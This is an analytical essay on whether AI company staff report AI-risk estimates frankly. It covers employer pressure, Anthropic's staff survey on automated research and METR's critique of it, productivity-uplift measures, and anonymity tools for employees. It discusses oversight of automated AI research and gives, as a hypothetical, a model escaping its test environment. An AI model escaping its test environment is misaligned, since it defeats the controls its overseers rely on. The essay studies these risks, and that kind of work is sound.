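A reader who knew the safe figure m, and the weight λ that a staff member gives it relative to their own belief p, could recover that belief from the reported estimate r, since p = r + λ(r − m). But nobody knows λ. If the report is 8% and the safe figure is 2%, the belief is 14% if λ is 1, 20% if λ is 2 and 26% if λ is 3.

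The safe figure may not be low. At a company whose chief executive has publicly said 25%, as Amodei has, though for a vaguer outcome than extinction, the safe figure might be near 25%. An employee there who believes 20% would report about 23% under the same pressure, while an equally worried employee at a company that favors 2% would report 8%. A journalist comparing the two would conclude that one company's staff are nearly three times as worried, when the only difference is which figure their employers favor.

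### Staff who give alarming figures anyway

Employees already say frightening things about AI under their own names. In the Palisade videos, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called this "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Nolan puts the number above 1,300). Signing is not the same as giving a probability, but the number of signatures shows that asking for restraint is hardly a fringe act inside these companies.

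Hubinger's case is particularly hard to explain as marketing. He had been giving such warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk in which he guessed that an AI that thought it could kill us would do so. Newton points out that Claude didn't exist then and Anthropic was nowhere near a giant stock market listing. Hubinger still led alignment science at Anthropic when Newton wrote, two days after the post. This suggests that giving a high risk estimate doesn't automatically end a career, though one senior employee's experience doesn't guarantee the same for a junior one.

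This evidence rules out the simplest worry, that fear of the employer keeps every public estimate near zero, but it doesn't show that public estimates represent what staff think. Suppose that at a company of 100 people, 70 believe the risk is 2% and 30 believe it is 20%, for an average of 7.4%. Half of the worried employees speak up, but only a tenth of the others do, because "I'm not very worried" seldom seems worth posting. The public hears 15 people say 20% and seven say 2%, for an average of about 14%. That is almost twice the average for the whole staff, even though everyone who spoke was honest. The Palisade videos could have this bias, since an AI safety nonprofit collected them to help worried people reach the public.

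The figures are also vague enough that they could hide shading. Someone who says "over 10%" or "at least 10%" could believe the risk is 11% or 60%, so nobody can average or score these answers. Ten percent may just be an acceptable number to say publicly. Geoffrey Hinton's range starts at 10%, and in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave 10% when asked about humans losing control of advanced AI. A platform that required a single number would provide information that these public statements leave out.

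The risk of speaking frankly also depends on what an employee discloses. Once a chief executive has put AI risk at 25%, an employee who says 10% risks little. It would take more nerve to say that the latest model did badly on a particular safety test, or that one's own manager ignored a warning. Someone on a safety team might also need some nerve to say 0.1%. Staff seem fairly willing to give general figures for AI risk, at least at companies whose leaders do the same. It is much less certain that they would publish the evidence behind those figures, which outsiders need more than the figures themselves.

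### Why companies and universities disagree

If AI company staff are more worried than other researchers, readers need to know why before deciding whose estimate to trust. The most useful evidence comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers about the possibility that AI will take over AI research and improve itself faster and faster. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest came from nonprofits and elsewhere in the industry.

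Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to such automation through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Most of those who expressed little concern were academics. All the company researchers described regular discussions of the subject at work, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions, while many of the academics had given the subject little thought.

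The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, about one in seven of whom agreed, and found ten of the participants through recommendations and professional contacts. One author developed the themes alone, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, sorted participants into the categories used for the charts. Most of the academics had published or presented work on related subjects, so the gap between company staff and ordinary academics could be wider than the study found. Still, the participants spoke anonymously, which should have reduced the pressure to repeat a company line.

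One explanation for the divide is that company staff know more. They see new models first, and a former employee told the interviewers that people inside remember which objections "just turned out to be false" over the years. Coxon likewise told NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) that his concerns came from seeing firsthand how fast the systems were improving. If this is the main reason, outsiders should move their own estimates toward those of staff.

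Selection could produce the same divide even if company staff knew no more than other researchers. Participants at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, and Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Suppose that 1,000 equally well-informed researchers are split evenly between those who put the risk at 2% and those who put it at 20%. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second take jobs at AI companies, the estimates of company staff will average 15.5% and those of the others just under 10%. An outsider who took this difference as evidence of inside information would be wrong.

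The remaining explanation for the gap is self-interest. Skeptical participants said that frontier companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Someone who exaggerates how soon AI will improve itself will probably exaggerate the danger too. But academics have interests too. One PhD student said that people who raise such scenarios in academia risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described a culture in which anyone who doesn't criticize seems not to know enough. A company researcher thought academics could lose funding for raising these scenarios, though that is secondhand. The gap may come from exaggeration by company staff, timidity among academics, or both.

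RAI's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyzed the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers and found that most were not preoccupied with extinction. But this measures which concerns people bring up, and a researcher who worries mainly about fraud can still give a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five percent was the typical answer to the 2022 survey's question about extinction or similarly severe outcomes.

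Better evidence would come from following the same people over time and changing who sees their answers.

| Test | If knowledge explains the gap | If selection does | If interest does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask people before and after they join a company | Estimates change as they see internal evidence | Estimates were already different | Estimates change once they have shares and a career there |
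| Publish evidence that was internal | Outsiders move toward staff | The gap mostly stays | The gap mostly stays |
| Compare public answers with secret ones | Little difference | Little difference | A clear difference |
| Score forecasts about new models | Staff do better | Staff needn't do better | Errors lean the way that pays |

No single row is enough to distinguish the explanations. For example, if people's estimates rise after they join, that fits both knowledge and interest, and one would have to compare their public and secret answers to tell which. Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned fits all three explanations, since senior people see more, often joined earlier and usually own more shares. The four former company employees interviewed might have helped, because they keep some of the knowledge and may have less of the interest. They had mixed views about how clear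 the path is, but four people are too few to support a conclusion.

All three explanations are probably partly true, and how much each one explains may differ by question. Knowledge should matter most for questions about what next year's models can do. It should matter less for whether society would survive a disaster, because company staff have no obvious advantage there and their earlier beliefs can influence their answers more.

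### Forecasts and reports of wrongdoing

Legal protection could make frankness less risky, but much depends on what the law protects. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. A law that protects employees who report wrongdoing would do little for someone in his position who wanted to keep the job, since he was making a forecast and had no broken rule to report.

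A broader law might protect anyone who warns of a serious danger, even if the company has broken no rule. But someone would still have to decide whether "I think there's a 15% chance" counts as a warning or an opinion. The employee would have a stronger case with evidence, such as the results of a failed test, but the employer can call that evidence confidential. A law that lets an employee take a concern to a regulator also doesn't necessarily let them post it on a website where the public votes on it.

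Such a law can forbid a company to fire someone, but it can't make colleagues friendly or get a person invited to the next important meeting. For an employee whose job is safe, λ mostly represents losses of this kind.

Requiring companies to disclose more would avoid part of the problem. If a company had to publish its test results, an employee could cite them or change an estimate without revealing a secret. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favored some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far AI has automated AI research. Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use, which would make outsiders even more dependent on what employees choose to tell them.

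Until then, the separate field for probabilities discussed earlier would also give staff some protection. If an employee writes "15%, because the new model got out of its test environment twice", the employer may tolerate the forecast but punish the employee for disclosing the reason. With separate fields, the employee could enter the number now and leave the reason blank, or take the reason to someone who is allowed to hear it.

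## How well staff estimates have held up

The first premise of the transfer argument is that staff know something about AI risk that outsiders don't. Staff clearly see things that outsiders can't, but an employee can watch an unreleased model work all day and still be bad at quantifying what it can do. Even a frank estimate from that employee could mislead people.

Most of the evidence on staff estimates concerns Anthropic, which has repeatedly asked its staff how capable its models are and how much they speed up work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has checked some of the results. In these surveys, staff assessed models they use at work, where one would expect their estimates to be most accurate. They weren't asked for the probability of a catastrophe.

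### Sixteen employees and one question

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The company treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, reasoning that if a model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, it couldn't automate research anywhere else either.

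Anthropic had tests for such abilities, but its models already did so well on most of them that the tests could no longer rule much out. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it.

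The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% had to pick the same option as one who put it at 45%. If the model then failed to reach that level, the first employee's estimate would have a squared error of 0.0001 and the second's 0.2025, but the survey recorded the same answer for both. Even if every employee had chosen this option, their average estimate could have been anywhere from zero to just under 50%.

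The wording also suggested an expected answer. Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after a level in its safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards, and told staff at the top that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling that level out or in. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees who did expect to see them had to contradict the table's premise.

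Five of the 16 participants at first chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic followed up with them by direct message and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then stated in the risk report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

That was wrong, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In the summary of its original review, METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic could have accurately reported that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer.

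Contacting only the employees who gave worrying answers is easier to defend than it sounds. Suppose 20 of 100 employees think a model meets some threshold, and one in ten employees, whatever their view, misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Then 26 people tick the worrying answer, 8 of them by mistake. If the company checks with all 26, those 8 correct themselves and the count falls to 18, which is closer to the true figure of 20. But the company never finds the two worried employees who ticked the reassuring box by mistake, so checking can only lower the count. If a third of the remaining 18 also back down when their employer asks them to explain their answers, the count falls to 12.

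METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It classed this as a minor issue, along with the framing and the small sample. But the sample size matters, because if one in ten of the company's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

METR considered two other problems more significant. One was the lowest option, and the other was that staff may not be calibrated about AI's effect on their work, as METR had found with software developers in an earlier trial. METR especially doubted that people could judge how much a model would improve with better tools when they had spent little time using it.

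METR also thought the survey set too high a bar by asking about AI replacing researchers. AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people still chose the direction of research. That could make AI progress dramatically faster without replacing any researcher outright. Even if all sixteen answers about replacement had been perfectly calibrated, they would have left out much of the danger.

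Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. The staff therefore seem to have been right, but "below 50%" is such a weak claim that being right about it is little evidence of good judgment.

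For future surveys, METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and details of how much access each person had to the model and for how long. A risk platform could easily adopt all of this. The access details may be the most useful, since readers could not otherwise tell an employee who used a model for an hour from one who trained it. METR made these suggestions under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although the company removed nothing.

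### What staff mean by a speed-up

Anthropic has also asked staff how much AI increases their productivity. In 2025, Huang and colleagues surveyed 132 employees and asked for their names on the form. Employees of a company that sells AI tools may not want to tell their employer, under their own names, that the tools don't help much. An anonymous form would reduce that pressure, but employees who misjudge the effect of AI would still misjudge it.

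The reported productivity gains have grown quickly. On LessWrong, *wunan's shortform* relays a critic's remarks about an earlier Anthropic system card, the document that accompanies a new model. The card gave a median self-reported gain of 2x for heavy users and a mean of over 3x, but the critic suspected that these numbers were inflated. Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it kept from general release, and that model's system card put the "productivity uplift" at about 4x.

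Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research objected that nobody outside could tell what this meant. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he separates several quantities that people call uplift:

- **Serial labor acceleration.** Imagine that staff lost all AI help but could do X hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The uplift is the X at which the company would find this as good as what it has now.
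- **Parallel labor acceleration.** Imagine instead that the company lost AI but had X times as many equally skilled staff. This is worth less for the same X, because a team of four seldom gets four times as much done as one person.
- **Current work acceleration.** This is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- **Share of work done by AI.** Examples include the proportion of code that AI wrote, which is hard to convert into any of the others.

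An honest engineer can give very different figures for how much AI helped her in the same week. Suppose she spends 20 hours in meetings and planning experiments, and 20 hours using AI to produce code that would have taken her 100 hours alone. She is five times as fast at coding, but three times as fast overall, because the whole week's work would have taken 120 hours instead of 40. However, 60 of those 100 coding hours would have gone into charts and tools that add almost nothing to her project, and that she wouldn't have bothered to make without AI. The rest of her work would have taken 60 hours without AI, so AI multiplied the value of her week by only 1.5.

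None of her three figures is the rate at which the company's models improve. Greenblatt estimates that rate from serial labor acceleration in two steps. If L is the speed-up in labor and C is the growth in computing power for experiments, each compared with a baseline of 1, then progress in algorithms speeds up by

A = L^0.55 × C^0.45

With no extra computing power, C is 1, and a fourfold increase in labor speed gives 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Researchers who work four times as fast still have to wait for their experiments. Greenblatt then assumes that algorithms supply two-thirds of all AI progress and that bigger training runs, which carry on at the old pace, supply the rest:

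overall speed-up = (2/3) × A + 1/3

The result is about 1.75. The table applies the same formula to other labor speeds, with no extra computing power.

| Serial labor acceleration | Progress in algorithms | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.75x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2x |
| 12x | 3.9x | 2.9x |

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers a labor exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those values a 4x labor speed-up would speed up overall progress by about 1.3x or 2.1x, respectively.

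He thought it very unlikely that Mythos Preview had given Anthropic 4x in the serial sense. His low-confidence guess was 1.55x, and he expected that well-informed employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x if they had the definition in front of them. If he had believed the 4x figure, his median forecast for an AI that automates coding would have moved from four years away to about 1.3. A reader's forecast could therefore depend heavily on which of four definitions a Slack poll had used.

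Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing, which would mean roughly 40x. The figure is 5.3x in Greenblatt's model, and he reports that it is about 8x in another group's model. He suggests that Anthropic either has an unusual model of how labor affects progress or doesn't think its poll measures labor speed at all.

Output is another separate quantity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa tried to estimate from this how much researchers had sped up, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One commenter on his model considered the case where coding had taken half of an engineer's time and useful work requires code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then free only half the week,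 so output could at most double. An eightfold rise means that the other work has also sped up, that engineers do less of it for each piece of code, or that they are writing code they would once have skipped. Another participant said his team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

### Perceived speed and measured speed

Clearer definitions wouldn't help if people can't tell how much AI speeds them up. METR tested this in a randomized trial between February and June 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. On average, the developers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

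The tools are now far better, so the slowdown doesn't show their current effect. The error in perception is more likely to have lasted, since it concerns people rather than tools, but its size may have changed. According to METR, this is the only known study to collect both beliefs and experimental measurements of the same quantity from the same people. All other evidence that self-reports tend to be too high comes from comparing different studies of different groups.

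METR began another study in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but the new data were unreliable, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure time well when someone ran several AI agents at once.

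Developers' refusals to work without AI probably made it look less helpful than it was. Suppose AI doubles the speed of five developers and makes another five 10% faster, for an average of 1.55x. If four of the first five refuse to work without it, the average among the remaining six is 1.25x. Experiments therefore become less reliable as AI becomes more helpful, and researchers have to rely on asking people instead.

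In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked about the value of their work, not only their speed, and defined valuable work as work that they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. One question was how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another was how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement.

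The median speed-up was 3x, while the median gain in value was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. METR had expected the value figures to be lower than the speed-up, for the reason the engineer's charts illustrate, but it had not expected the way answers differed among the value questions. Two of those questions should have produced nearly the same answer but didn't, and the question about copies should have produced a higher answer but didn't clearly do so. Respondents evidently didn't have a single stable number in mind when they answered.

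The answers were still fairly consistent. Only ten people gave answers so contradictory that METR removed them, and the remaining answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated. But consistent answers can still be wrong, since someone could overestimate by half every time. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect the public work of only two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

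METR's own employees reported the lowest gains of any group. They may have learned from the trial that people overestimate how much AI helps them. They may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps less. METR weakly favors the first explanation. If it is right, feedback about earlier errors can improve people's estimates, which is encouraging for any platform that plans to score them.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents were not a random sample. Presumably few of them worked at frontier companies, so the medians are weak evidence about Anthropic. The survey is more useful for its advice to AI companies, which is to define carefully what they are measuring, ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or people who study productivity about their colleagues' gains. Greenblatt similarly preferred the views of employees who understand the different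 definitions to those of an unbiased sample of everyone.

This advice is hard to follow on an open question-and-answer site, where anyone who sees a question can answer it. A platform could first ask employees a short comprehension question, such as whether the engineer described above should report her gain in value as 1.5x or 3x. Managers may have a better view of the whole team, but they usually also have more to gain from the company's success.

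### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best check so far on what staff believe about the pace of AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

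Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

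That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. With other reasonable assumptions about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger than it was.

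Staff gave METR a much larger number for a different quantity. In informal Slack polls in October, staff voted with emoji and said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Nobody had asked staff how fast the models were improving, so the larger number doesn't show that they were exaggerating sixfold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the two numbers may be consistent. Cotra starts from the doubling of overall progress. Training compute hadn't sped up, so algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor speed has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner and need still more speed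 to keep up the pace, so Cotra arrives at a labor speedup of roughly 10x.

The poll could be right, but the match with 12x doesn't confirm it, because almost any poll result would have fallen within the range that METR's assessment implies. If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, and we square as Cotra does, the low end of METR's range (1.3x) implies a labor speed-up of only about 2x, and the high end (3x) implies 16x. Cotra's figure is also for a serial speed-up across all of a researcher's work, while someone reacting with an emoji may have been thinking only of coding.

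The interviews produced more useful information than the polls. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the faster pace. METR judged that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October, but it called this estimate subjective, and Anthropic's staff had reached no consensus on the share. Staff can see how their own work has changed more easily than they can tell why the whole company is faster. A platform would probably do better to ask them about their own work and leave the estimate of AI's overall effect to someone with the company's records.

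Outsiders can't check METR's calculation either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

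### Earlier estimates in hindsight

METR's assessment comes close to a test suggested earlier, showing outsiders internal evidence to see whether they move toward staff's views. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, but that after eleven weeks with the company's data, most of the team believed progress had doubled. Mowshowitz also notes that someone looking only at public models can argue that Mythos was a single jump with no lasting change in pace, but that scores from unreleased models make this argument hard to sustain. On this question, what insiders know seems to explain a good part of the gap between their views and those of outsiders.

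Several outsiders had guessed too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. This is about what his formula gives for his guess of a 1.55x labor speed-up. Cotra also underestimated capabilities. In January she predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by early March, though with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and that she considered her forecast much too conservative.

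Putting Anthropic's 4x poll result through Greenblatt's formula without discounting it gives 1.75x, much closer to METR's 2x than the sceptical estimate was. This doesn't prove that the poll was accurate, because METR's figure describes a later month, when staff had better models, and some of the acceleration had other causes. An inflated estimate of labor speed could also have canceled out an error in the formula. But the outsiders may have discounted the staff's estimates too much, even if they were right that people overrate their own speed.

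Anthropic's official public estimates also look somewhat low. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x, which was compatible with METR's later figure but again didn't show how close to 2 Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

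The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as the threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than the progress it had observed.

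The August wording has the same flaw as the February survey. A statement that the speed-up is below 2 covers both 1.1 and 1.97, just as "below 50%" covers both 1% and 45%. In both cases, Anthropic's staff could have told readers much more without changing their views. On a platform where questions called for a central estimate and a range, "just under 2, possibly more" would have been the natural answer, though an employee would still have had to be willing to post it.

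## Anonymity and proof of employment

An employee who won't post "just under 2, possibly more" under a real name might still post it anonymously. Anonymity is the most obvious way to support the second premise of the transfer argument, that staff will say frankly what they know. Some staff probably want it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in the October 2026 open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way OpenAI handled their firing had left former colleagues afraid to speak.

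An answer can be anonymous to some people but not to others. The platform may know who wrote it even when readers see no name. A platform can avoid learning the name, but the employer may still work out who the writer is, because the employer runs the company's email and knows who saw which test results. A survey can hide each person's answer even from the analyst who adds up the results.

### What people write without their names

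In its early years Quora required real names but let users hide theirs on any answer. Peddinti, Korolova and colleagues (2014), in *Cloak and Swagger*, collected 1.2 million Quora answers to see which subjects drew the most anonymous ones. About 17% of answers were anonymous, but the share was 41% on questions about the data company Palantir. Users also gave anonymous answers to a question on how employees of the games company Zynga felt about a fall in its share price.

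These shares are too high because the researchers' program also counted users who had only hidden their names from search engines. When the team checked samples by hand, the overall share was 8%, but it was still 30% for the 14 most anonymous subjects, which included Palantir.

People hide their names when they discuss a company from the inside, but it is harder to show that they would otherwise have kept quiet. The best evidence comes from a discussion site for US soldiers, which Guo and Caine (2021) describe in the literature review of *Anonymity, User Engagement, Quality, and Trolling on Q&A Sites*. When the site stopped allowing anonymous comments, members logged in as often as before but commented less. The quality of the comments also improved, so anonymity may bring in more answers while lowering their average quality.

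Chen (2021), in *Reputational Self-Censorship*, used the Chinese site Zhihu to separate fear of other people from fear of the state. Zhihu's anonymous option hides a writer from other users but not from the government, so it protects only against other users' reactions. People chose it more often when they shared personal experience, joined a debate, mentioned specific times and places, or discussed subjects that were divisive but not politically sensitive. AI company staff may want anonymity for similar reasons, since AI risk is also divisive and their most useful testimony is personal and specific.

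In the earlier model of shading, anonymity would lower λ, the weight an employee puts on a safe figure. If the safe figure is 2% and λ falls from 2 to 0.5, an employee who believes the risk is 20% reports 14% instead of 8%. Nobody has measured how far anonymity lowers λ for AI company staff.

Anonymous answers don't seem to be worse than named ones. Guo and Caine had raters judge 3,000 answers from three sites without seeing who wrote them. Anonymity had no direct effect on how well written the answers were or on their lasting value. However, anonymous answers contained more trolling, which included insults and replies that ignored the question.

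| Site | Name shown | Trolling | Average upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Answers | None | 40% | 1.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Pseudonym | 24% | 1.1 |
| Zhihu | None | 26% | 7.2 |
| Zhihu | Pseudonym | 14% | 13.0 |
| Zhihu | Real name | 12% | 23.6 |
| Quora | None | 7% | 23.9 |
| Quora | Real name | 5% | 165.5 |

Only 41 of the Quora answers were anonymous, so the figures for them are rough. Quora kept these answers out of the feeds of the writers' followers, so the gap in upvotes there doesn't necessarily mean that readers distrust anonymous answers.

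Ul Haq, Braud and Hui (2020), in *Community Matters more than Anonymity*, found that anonymous Quora answers were 39% longer on average than named ones, but no more positive or negative in tone. Among health answers, the only significant difference *Anonymous Quorans are still Quorans, just anonymous* reports is that readers' appreciation of anonymous answers rose with length. Readers who can't see who wrote an answer may treat its length as a sign of effort or knowledge, which would reward padding on a platform for risk estimates.

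### Checking a work email address

Readers of an anonymous risk estimate also need to know that its author works at an AI company. Blind, an app on which employees discuss their workplaces, checks this by email. A new user enters a work address, types the code sent there into the app, and then chooses an anonymous username. Harvard D3's *Blind* reports more than 3.2 million users.

Blind promises in its app description, reposted by Mergeek, that account data are completely disconnected from the email check, so the company can't even recover a forgotten password. Users have to take this on trust, but in 2018 the company left a database containing work email addresses exposed, possibly for weeks. The company estimated that this affected about 10% of its users, according to Gizmodo's *Blind Says Security Lapse That Exposed User Data Was 'Our Mistake'*. According to LinuxSecurity, the database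 also included posts, private comments and passwords stored with MD5, an outdated method.

The employer is a more serious problem because it controls the inbox. Blumble notes that the employer may be able to see who requested a code. It can also try to block the app, as Tesla employees complained their company was doing (Business Insider India, *Tesla employees are complaining that the company is trying to block Blind*).

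A code request shows only that someone joined, but an employer can combine it with other facts. Suppose 5% of a company's staff have requested codes, and an anonymous post describes a safety test that only 12 people saw. The author must be one of those 12 and must have requested a code. There is about a 57% chance (0.95¹¹) that none of the other 11 requested one, in which case the employer knows who wrote the post.

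### Vetting by a trusted third party

An outside organization can check employment without using the company's email. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter backing Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for surveillance of US citizens or for autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the organizers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, verified the signatures and let people sign anonymously. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* counted over 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous.

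More than 200 employees were therefore willing to rely on outsiders to keep their names secret. But they all signed the same text, which reveals much less about a person than an answer in their own words.

An employee might show a vetter a badge or pay slip on a video call. The vetter would then confirm to the risk platform that the account belongs to a real employee. Readers, the employer and the platform needn't learn the employee's name, but the vetter would. A vetter who keeps a list of names could lose it or be ordered to give it to a court.

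Courts have repeatedly made Glassdoor, a site for anonymous reviews of employers, identify its users. *Court Orders Glassdoor to Reveal Reviewers' Identities* (Smith, 2017) reports an order to name eight users to a grand jury investigating fraud. The digital-rights group EFF wrote that an appeals court's ruling in *U.S. v. Glassdoor* would make grand jury demands for anonymous speakers' identities valid "virtually every time". Companies can also seek such orders themselves. *Glassdoor ordered to unmask former toy company employees who posted scathing criticism* (Thier, 2022) describes an order that the toy company Zuru won in 2022 to unmask former employees who had criticized it.

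The vetter doesn't have to know who owns which account. Suppose the vetter puts 200 cards with different random codes into a box, and each verified employee draws one without showing it to anyone. Each code opens one account, so nobody can open several. If a court demanded names, the vetter could say who took part but not who wrote a particular post. Cryptographers have devised ways to do the same thing online.

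### Cryptographic proofs of membership

Cryptography can also replace the vetter. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The software developer Aztec explains how StealthNote, a message board for employees, uses one:

1. The employee signs in with a work account run by Google. Google returns a signed token containing the employee's name and email address, along with a short code, or fingerprint, calculated from the message.
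2. The employee's browser produces a proof that Google signed the token, that the email address belongs to the company's domain, and that the fingerprint matches the message.
3. Anyone can check the proof with Google's public key. The name, address and signature never leave the employee's device.

*Nozee* is a similar tool, and its developers point out that its server, unlike Blind's, never receives a work email address. A lapse like the one in 2018 therefore could not expose users' work addresses.

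But Google may still be able to identify the author. In the design Aztec describes, the fingerprint is public, and Google has already put the same fingerprint into a token with the employee's name. If Google kept a record of these tokens, it could look up the author of any message. For Google DeepMind staff, Google is also the employer. Mixing a secret random number into the fingerprint before Google signs it would prevent this lookup, although a company's account administrators might still see who had signed in to the site.

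The proof also concerns only an email address, so it can't distinguish a safety researcher from a press officer. And since every message has its own proof, one employee could post 50 messages that seem to come from 50 people. A site can prevent this by attaching a tag that is always the same for the same person. However, if the tag were just a hash of the email address, an employer could compute it for everyone on the staff list and find the match. Each employee would instead have to enroll once with a secret that is used to compute the tag. Enrollment might reveal who had joined, but it wouldn't reveal which messages they had written.

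### Identification from facts and writing style

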